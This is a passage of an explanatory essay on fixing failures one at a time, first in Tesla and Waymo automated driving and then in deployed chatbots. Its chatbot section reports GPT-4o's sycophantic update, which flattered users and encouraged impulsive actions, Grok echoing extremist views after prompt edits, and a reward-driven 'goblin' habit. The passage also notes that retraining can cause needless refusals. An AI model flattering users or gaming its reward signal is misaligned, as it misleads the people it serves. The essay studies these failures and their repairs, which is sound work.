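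The hydroplaning update may have applied to a fairly large share of crashes. Losses of control on slippery roads made up 31 percent of the crashes in the agency's three main categories. Some of those roads were presumably icy or snowy, but if half of the slippery-road crashes involved hydroplaning, the update could have applied to about 16 percent of the total. The same share for the 2021 emergency-light update is perhaps 2 to 5 percent.

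There is no good evidence of how well the hydroplaning update worked. Six of the 20 crashes the agency counted after the recall were losses of control on slippery roads, but the agency did not report whether those cars had the update or whether the roads were wet or icy.

NHTSA had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall. It asked why Tesla had left the updates out of the recall, how much Tesla expected each one to reduce crashes, and how much crashes had fallen since. Tesla could reasonably argue that the recall dealt with weak controls on the driver, and that wet roads and turn lanes are separate problems. But because Tesla released the two updates outside the recall, it filed no public recall report on them, and the public knows little about them beyond their purpose.

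### How an older feature led Waymo's cars past school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its system is Level 4, which means it does all the driving within set areas and conditions and must handle its own failures. The car can request advice from remote staff, but no driver can take over, which makes it easier to see what a software repair achieves by itself.

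Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin, and similar reports came from Atlanta. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo explains the failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features to keep them out of the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or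 its stop arm out.

Keeping out of a bus's way and updating how a car predicts traffic are both sensible. The failure appeared only when the new predictions fed into the older feature, so a test of either the predictions or the feature alone could easily have missed it.

The number of possible conflicts of this kind grows faster than the number of features. Among n features there are

n(n − 1)/2

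pairs. With 30 features there are 435 pairs, and the thirty-first adds 30 more. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find out which ones do. A patch counts as a feature here as well. A rule that slows the car for flashing lights, for example, has to work alongside whatever rules the car has about keeping up with traffic and letting emergency vehicles pass. Each patch therefore adds to the testing that every later change requires, and a general fix to a shared component such as prediction can disturb many features at once.

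Waymo's remedy addressed this particular conflict between the two rules. A car should now stay stopped for a school bus with active signals rather than move out of the way. The company installed the change on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, along with other, unspecified improvements around school buses. It could do this quickly because it owns every car. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete.

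As described, the remedy only stops the priority-vehicle feature from overriding one rule, so it might not help if the new predictions caused the feature to err elsewhere. It also depends on the car recognising that the bus's signals are active.

### Violations after the fix

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the new software, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

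That explanation does not account for the violations that followed. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The five new violations in eight weeks are only weak evidence of improvement on the earlier rate of 1.5 a week. If holidays took up three of those weeks, there was still one violation per school week, and at the earlier rate a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

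The violation of 12 January 2026 is the best documented, thanks to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

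In this case the car seems to have moved because it received a wrong answer, a different cause from the one in the recall report. The remedy could not have helped, because the rule about remaining stopped applies only if the car registers that the signals are active. The car's query suggests that its software was uncertain about signals that should have been obvious in clear daylight. The human check meant to resolve that uncertainty also failed.

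In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman had already doubted that the recall report explained everything, because many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped before reaching the bus. Waymo's report attributes 12 citations to the behaviour it describes, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The difference may include violations that brought no citation, but some violations may also have had other causes.

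The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. The district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed.

### Whether to stop driving near school buses

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had a better fix. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's request, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent software fixes sufficient.

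Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its system could handle. It could have avoided pickup hours, bus routes or scheduled stops. Such a restriction, like limiting Autosteer to certain roads, doesn't require knowing why the cars fail.

The drawback is considerable, because the district's hours total more than eight a day and include both rush hours. Some passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Koopman estimates that Waymo's 200 cars had 24 violations, a rate of 12 percent, against about 1 percent for local drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car, and if it meets ten times as many school buses, most of the difference disappears.

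Koopman quotes Assistant Chief Pickford of the school district's police as saying that about 98 percent of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune. Comparing the fleet with individual drivers is a little unfair, because Waymo's cars run the same software and so are more like a single driver who meets hundreds of buses. But shared software also means that a working fix corrects every car at once, while any fault it leaves behind remains in all of them.

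Waymo has since restricted its cars in response to other problems. After failures around construction zones in 2026, it limited freeway driving until it could find the causes. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it started installing new software (Waymo, 2026). After its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). These measures resemble what the Austin district had asked for.

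### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the school-bus remedy was adequate and what had caused the later violations. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had fully installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is keeping the total confidential, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reported.

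Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but that period was also longer, so the fix may still have reduced the weekly rate. About eight weeks passed between the first known event, on 22 September, and the end of the installation. If the later incidents were spread over 30 school weeks, the weekly rate could have fallen by up to about 70 percent. If they all happened before March, in roughly 12 school weeks, the rate fell by less than a third.

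Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which makes the shorter period more likely and is the best sign that the cars eventually improved. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, 20 school weeks would have brought about 30, so having none would be very unlikely to be luck. Missed violations are less of a concern in Austin than elsewhere because the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. If the improvement is real, it came months after the November remedy, and a later change probably caused much of it.

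The table runs roughly from the narrowest repair to the most general.

| Repair | What the change acts on | Place on the scale | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights in Joppa | FSD's behaviour at one intersection | Patch for one place | Reports from all locations rose from 58 to 80, with no rate available |
| Waymo and school buses | A conflict between two driving rules | Patch for one interaction | Violations continued into 2026; Waymo reports no citations since March |
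| Turn lanes and hydroplaning | One road layout and one road condition | Two patches, with hydroplaning probably the wider | No published results |
| Glare and fog | The warning that the cameras cannot see well | General across obstacles, but only in poor visibility | May have affected 3 of 9 crashes; investigation upgraded |
| Summon | Camera-blockage checks, gate detection and the occupancy network | Five patches and one general fix to perception | Investigation closed because incidents were rare and minor |

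## What fixing failures one at a time can achieve

How much a long series of patches can achieve depends on whether most of the risk lies in a few scenarios or is spread across thousands.

### Two fleets with the same crash rate

Suppose two fleets each have 100 crashes per billion miles. In the concentrated fleet, ten scenarios cause 90 of those crashes, nine each, and a thousand rare scenarios cause the other ten. In the dispersed fleet, ten thousand scenarios are equally common, so each causes one crash per 100 billion miles. Engineers then perfectly patch the ten most common scenarios in the concentrated fleet and any ten in the dispersed fleet.

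| | Concentrated fleet | Dispersed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per billion miles before the patches | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes per billion miles after ten patches | 10 | 99.9 |
| Patches needed to reach 10 crashes per billion miles | 10 | 9,000 |

The same amount of work cuts one crash rate by 90 percent and the other by 0.1 percent, a change too small to show up in any crash statistics.

The dispersed fleet's engineers would also struggle to identify what to patch. After a billion miles, each manufacturer has a file of about 100 crashes. In the concentrated fleet's file, each of the ten main scenarios appears about nine times. In the dispersed fleet's file, nearly every crash involves a different scenario, and there is only about a 40 percent chance that at least two crashes share one.

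What counts as one scenario depends on the fix. For a patch that detects flashing lights, emergency scenes are a separate scenario, accounting for about 11 percent of frontal-plane crashes. But if engineers could make the car brake reliably for anything solid in its path, fire trucks, trailers and unlit cars would become one large scenario with one fix. A general fix can therefore prevent many crashes even in a fleet where patches prevent almost none.

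### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that automated driving resembles the dispersed fleet. In a post introducing a position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a "drive/fail/fix" process might never make the cars acceptably safe, because real-world surprises may have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare events are individually negligible but numerous enough to matter in total.

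In the workshop slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles. The first case has 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles, so the testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles. The testers see about 1 percent of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

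The limit is practical, since more miles would eventually help. If every fix worked perfectly, halving the rate of surprises in the second case would take about 69 billion miles and 50,000 repairs. Two million cars, each driving 5,000 miles a year on the system, would cover that distance in about seven years, but the software and the roads would have to stay the same throughout.

The tail may be this heavy because ordinary things combine in so many ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car can go once the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may lack this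 combination. Twenty such yes-or-no details can combine in about a million ways.

A forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, also attributes rare problems to such combinations, but objects that a real tail must stop somewhere because, for example, an insurance company's losses have a maximum. The harm from one car crash has a maximum too, but Koopman's argument is about the number of different surprises, which can be finite and still far too large to work through.

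Nobody seems to have measured how heavy the tail is for driving. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the 2018 slides. In his recent essay, he cites news reports of robotaxi failures and treats the companies' reliance on remote assistants as an admission that they can't train for everything. This is a reasonable inference, although a company might want human advice on call even if the tail were thin.

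### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A manufacturer's own file of failures contains some evidence about the tail. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of failure types that appear exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures seen

If 40 of 100 failures are one-offs, the chance that the next failure will be a new type is about 40 percent. Any of the 100 reports could have arrived last, and it would have been a new type only if no other report shared its type, which is true of 40 of them. The estimate would be about 10 percent for the concentrated fleet and 99 percent for the dispersed one.

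The estimate also implies that if engineers perfectly fixed every type in the file, including all 40 one-offs, types they had never seen would still cause failures at about 40 percent of the original rate.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) cites the statistician I. J. Good's account that Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Böhme used it to estimate how likely automated software testing is to have missed a bug. He also cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below one divided by the number of observations, so with 100 failures the typical error is less than ten percentage points.

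Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, applied the estimate to reports from people testing software before release. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3 percent and the true figure was 27.7 percent. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 percent of the simulations, so a manufacturer with one file of reports should treat it as a best guess.

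The reports also have to resemble a random sample of the failures people encounter. A list with one entry per bug is useless, because every bug would appear to have occurred only once. An estimate from Tesla's crash data would mainly describe crashes severe enough to set off airbags.

The estimate depends just as much on how we define a type. Sorting crashes into NHTSA's three main categories leaves no one-offs, so the estimate is zero. If we instead describe each crash by its road, obstacle, weather, lighting and speed, nearly all of them are one-offs. To judge patches, we should count two failures as one type if the same repair would have prevented both.

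### The worst that can remain

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the Centre for Software Reliability in London, instead worked out the worst failure rate that could remain after a period of use. They stated the result in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996) and set out the derivation in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002).

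Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per mile, and engineers fix it perfectly the first time it does so. The chance that it survives t miles without causing a failure is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A fault contributes to future failures only if it survives, so the failure rate we should expect from it after t miles is

λe^(−λt)

This is small for a frequent fault, which engineers have almost certainly fixed by then, and for a very rare one, which hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

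e^(−λt)(1 − λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

The worst fault is thus one that would cause about one failure over the whole exposure. Putting λ = 1/t back into the expression gives 1/(e·t), and no fault can have a higher expected rate than that. For N faults:

expected remaining failure rate ≤ N/(e·t)

With 100 faults and a billion miles driven, the limit is about 37 failures per billion miles, or one per 27 million miles. In that worst case, each fault causes a failure once per billion miles on average, and about 37 of the 100 remain unfixed.

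The bound is attractive because it can be calculated without knowing how often each fault causes a failure. But it requires knowing N, and it can be very loose, as Koopman's two cases show.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Expected miles per surprise after a billion miles and perfect fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |
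| Minimum that the bound guarantees | 27 million | 27,000 |

With 100,000 kinds, the guarantee is much worse than the car's performance before anyone had fixed anything.

A tighter bound is possible if we know roughly how the fault rates vary. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argued that a fault deep in a program causes a failure only after a series of branches, so its rate is the product of many separate probabilities. Such products tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which rates vary over many powers of ten. For complex software, this makes the bound two or three times less pessimistic, which would raise the guarantee of 27 million miles to as much as 75 million. The argument depends on the branching structure of ordinary programs, so it may not apply to a neural network that detects obstacles.

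N is the harder problem, because nobody can be sure an estimate of it is close to the truth. Bishop and Bloomfield consider this the method's main limitation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a critique of such methods, quotes a guidance document that leaves out predictions of reliability from development data for lack of confidence in the results. A neural network has no list of separate faults to count, so for a car, N would have to be the number of kinds of situation it handles badly, which Koopman considers practically infinite.

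### Imperfect fixes and changing cars

The bound also holds only if every fix works at the first attempt. If each fault causes d failures before engineers correct it, the limit rises to N·d/(e·t). At three failures per fault, the guarantee in the example falls from 27 million miles to 9 million. Some real faults cause many more failures than that, as Waymo's did around school buses in Austin. A fault that engineers never manage to fix keeps causing failures at the same rate, however far the fleet drives.

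A fix can also introduce a fault. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, cites evidence that one in seven corrections was itself faulty. At that rate, and if corrections to the corrections go wrong equally often, 100 original faults become about 117 in all. An original fault that remains after a billion miles probably causes failures rarely, but one introduced in yesterday's update could cause a failure at every junction, because none of the earlier driving tested it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can raise the failure rate. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Repairs can also interact with older features, as happened around school buses.

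Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, reports that faulty fixes and small changes in use make the failure rate jump and then fall again, in a saw-tooth pattern. The bound should still hold over longer periods, but a major change in use invalidates it. In one of Bishop's examples, 99 percent of test runs take one branch of a program and 1 percent take the other, while users' runs split evenly between the two, which raises the limit on the failure rate 17-fold. Opening city streets to driver-assistance software that has driven mostly on motorways could be a change of this kind. In the running example, a 17-fold increase would cut the guarantee from 27 million miles to about 1.6 million.

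Cars that receive frequent over-the-air updates may never accumulate long exposure on the same software. Koopman (2025) notes in a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate earlier driving experience. On the strictest view, the exposure t restarts at zero whenever engineers retrain the main network. That may be about right when a new network replaces the old one, but it is too strict for a small change to one warning.

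Even if the failure rate per mile falls, the number of failures can rise as the fleet grows. If the rate halves while annual mileage triples, annual failures rise by 50 percent. A larger fleet also encounters rarer events. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, concluded from Koopman's argument that rare events would become visible once manufacturers put many more cars on the road. A surprise that arises once per 100 billion miles would occur about once a century in a fleet that drives a billion miles a year, and about once a year in a fleet that drives 100 billion.

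Because fixes take time, a fault causes more failures in a larger fleet before it is patched. Suppose a fault causes a failure every 10 million miles, the fleet drives 100 million miles a week, and a patch takes six weeks. The fault then causes about 60 more failures before the patch arrives. In a fleet a hundredth of the size, it would probably cause one more or none. If fixes were instant and perfect, each fault would cause exactly one failure in either fleet, and the larger fleet would only meet it sooner.

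### Adams's faults that almost never recur

A 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM is the best-known evidence on how failures divide among faults. According to Hatton, about 2 percent of the faults in Adams's data caused most of the failures that users saw. Littlewood and Strigini add that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

Advocates of either approach can cite these data. The 2 percent figure supports patching, because fixing a small number of faults removes most of the trouble. The other finding confirms that working software can contain a long tail of rare faults, although those faults hardly mattered to an individual IBM customer.

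Rare faults would matter more in a large fleet. If 2.4 million cars, roughly the number in NHTSA's FSD investigation, each ran their software for an hour a day, they would accumulate about 100,000 years of running time every year. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of running time would then cause about 20 a year. A thousand such faults would cause about 20,000 failures a year, though a single owner would almost never encounter any given one.

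Adams's data also give a reason not to fix every fault. If one correction in seven adds a fault, correcting a rare fault reduces the expected number of failures only if the rare fault would have caused failures more than a seventh as often as a typical new one. This reasoning ignores severity, so a rare fault that kills people may still be worth the risk of correcting. The data describe conventional programs on IBM's computers in the early 1980s, so the percentages may not apply to a network that recognises trucks.

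### The case for accumulating patches

When engineers fix failures as they appear, they tend to fix the most frequent ones first. They don't need to know in advance how risk is divided among scenarios, because they can find the largest risks from crash reports.

Real risk probably lies somewhere between the two invented fleets. Suppose there are ten thousand scenarios, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Perfect patches for the ten most common scenarios then remove 30 percent of the risk. Patching the next 90 removes about another 23 percent of the original risk, and so does patching the next 900. The benefit per patch falls quickly, but a manufacturer that stopped after ten patches because many rare scenarios remained would forgo a large reduction in risk.

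Littlewood and Strigini give a real example from tests of a command-and-control system, where the program kept improving but further improvement took more and more running time. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units. After 130, it was 1,054 units, more than three times as long, but the total running time needed to reach that point was almost 12 times as great.

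Koopman accepts that collecting data and fixing problems as they came up may have been enough while robotaxi fleets were small, as it was in the early days of aviation. But he argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is now if engineers had waited for planes to crash. He wants companies to act on an unusual case the first time they see it, before it causes harm.

The bound supports this. Suppose each fault causes 100 near misses for every crash, and engineers fix it after the first incident of either kind. The limit on the crash rate then falls by a factor of about 100. In the example with 100 faults and a billion miles, the guarantee improves from at most one crash per 27 million miles to at most one per 2.7 billion or about that. Level 2 systems produce many near misses because drivers often take over in time, but the manufacturer has to work out which takeovers prevented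 a crash.

A patch for one scenario may also help in others. Koopman's 2018 slides describe a tool called Hologram, which tests a perception network on a fleet's own recordings and then retrains it to make it more robust. His recent essay mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. An engineer who collected pictures of yellow raincoats after one incident might well improve the system's recognition of road workers too.

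Even a modest effect of this kind could change the result for the dispersed fleet. If each of the ten patches came from retraining and also halved the risk in 100 related scenarios, together they would cut the crash rate by 5.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If each halved the risk in 1,000 related scenarios, with no overlap between them, the cut would be about 50 percent, and the patches together would be close to a general fix.

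Retraining doesn't always have this effect. Koopman warns that it may fail to correct even the behaviour it targets, and cites Waymo's unsuccessful attempt to learn from Austin's school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning may be the cause, because engineers train the whole system at once to turn sensor data into driving, which makes it hard to tell which examples would correct a particular behaviour. Retraining can also make a network worse, as it did with one of the detectors in the *PaniCar* study.

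A held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in designing or training the fix, can show whether a patch helps with failures other than the one it targeted. After retraining a network on fire trucks at night, for example, engineers could test it on crossing trailers and unlit parked cars. If the network detects more of those too, with no more false alarms than before, the fire-truck examples have improved the shared model. If it improves only on fire trucks, the retraining is one more scenario-specific patch, and the other rare failures remain.

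## How single failures are patched in deployed language models

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Engineers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. They then train it to behave as they want, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The network contains no written rule that an engineer can find and correct. When someone reports a bad answer, the developer can add something around the network, train it further, or take it out of service.

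### Where a developer can intervene

| Intervention | What it reaches | Usual speed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | Every conversation that uses that prompt | Hours | Changes to answers that had nothing wrong with them |
| A filter on known inputs or outputs | Whatever matches the filter | Hours to days | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Extra training on examples of the failure | The examples, and an unknown range of similar cases | Weeks or more | New habits elsewhere, including needless refusals |
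| Withdrawal of the model version | Every fault that the version introduced, and none that it inherited | About a day | Loses the version's improvements too |

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Adding a line to it takes little work and has an effect almost at once. But this leaves the network unchanged, so whatever tendency caused the failure remains.

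A prompt line can also do damage that is hard to spot. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude Code, its programming assistant, to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words for a final response, according to InfoQ (2026). Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Broader tests, which compared results with and without parts of the prompt, then found a 3 percent drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Two other changes had also made the product worse that spring. One, meant to save costs, accidentally erased the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, Anthropic at first struggled to tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

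A filter blocks requests or answers that match a known failure. If it matches only the exact wording of a reported request, it will block almost nothing harmless, but a reworded request will get through. A broader filter has the same difficulty as a car that must pick out real hazards among harmless objects. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 90 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, a ratio of about eleven harmless requests to each dangerous one.

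Extra training changes the network itself, so it can help with cases that nobody has reported. It can also overcorrect. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons may refuse a parent who asks which houseplants are poisonous. Retraining is also slow, because engineers have to test the model again afterward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year.

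Withdrawing a version is the least targeted repair, and users notice it. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study of companion chatbots in which some users grieved when a chatbot's personality changed. A developer avoids this by stopping a version before release. CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns.

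Most of the evidence on how well these repairs work comes from the companies that made them, and the amount is growing. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected model behaviour and came with six reports covering the previous six months.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

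Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. This order was sensible because the prompt change gave partial relief while engineers carried out the slower, more complete fix.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, the company said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Waymo's school-bus failure had a similar cause: a new prediction method disrupted an older feature.

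OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the sycophancy. The company had given the update to a small number of users, who liked it by measures such as thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, a model trained on their ratings will score well on those ratings because of the fault, which also makes them a poor test of any repair.

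The company then changed its release process, saying it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics are good. These changes are the most general part of the response because they could stop a future faulty update, even if the fault had a different cause. The prompt line and the rollback dealt only with this update.

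The rollback removed the sycophancy that the April update had added, but it could not remove any that the earlier version already had. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the company announced further changes to training and prompts to steer the model away from it. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts includes measurements of sycophancy in the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell from them how much of the problem the rollback removed. Concern continued, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy was a response to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

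### xAI edits Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that also replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, xAI fixed it four times by editing its instructions.

In February, users found a line in the system prompt that directed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that the company reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not absorbed xAI's culture. The Decoder reported in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer even after the line was removed, and suspected that xAI was also controlling the answers in some other way.

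On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews so that no employee could change a prompt alone, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

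The next day Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible. The Decoder suggested it may have been, because the altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, which Grok could have applied to any subject. But the text of that instruction came from Grok itself, and chatbots can invent such text. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both topics.

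The worst failure came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact reported that xAI had revised Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. An update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had also brought discarded instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Engineers tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behaviour to three lines. In substance, these instructed Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. They made the model prone to echo extremist views in the posts it answered. xAI removed the old code and reorganised the system.

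This is better evidence of a cause than xAI offered for the earlier incidents, because the engineers compared Grok's behaviour with and without particular lines. It also shows that a harmless-looking instruction can affect more of a chatbot's behaviour than intended. A company might well ask a chatbot to match a user's tone with jokes and small talk in mind.

The general measures from May did not prevent the July failure. Tighter review of prompt edits may do little to stop a software update from restoring old instructions. The monitoring should have helped if it was in place, but the update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

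Within days the name reappeared in Grok 4, the company's new model. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Removing the three lines could not have prevented this, because the model could now find the first failure online. When users asked what it thought about a controversial topic, Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions, although nothing in its prompt required it to. The programmer Simon Willison attributed this to the model inferring from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult his views.

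xAI again added lines to the prompt. One called for "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Willison (2025) noticed that the company later added the words "even when asked" to that line, presumably because the original wording had left a gap. A comment in the prompt conceded that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. So xAI itself seems to have regarded the prompt edit as a stopgap.

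### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of 2026 is a verbal habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces through several generations of models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in odd metaphors. Because the habit was harmless and easy to count, OpenAI could follow its repair more closely than it could with flattery or hate speech.

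By GPT-5.4, OpenAI had a strong clue in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate under all other settings. OpenAI then examined the reward signal it had used to train the personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

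The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the habit of mentioning goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suspects a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of those answers mentioned goblins, and engineers later used model-written answers as examples for further training.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions fell. That step alone could have removed at most two-thirds of them, because the other third came from responses under other settings. The company also removed the reward and filtered training data containing the creature words. (A crude filter would have caught innocent text as well. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.)

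But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to adding a line to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. It also published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the line, which would be useful only if the habit was still in the network.

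OpenAI's repair of the reward is a general fix to the source of the habit, but it only affects models trained afterwards, so the company also needed a patch in the meantime. A developer that used only the prompt line would have had to keep adding such lines to every new model and every product built on it.

### Why blocking one jailbreak leaves others

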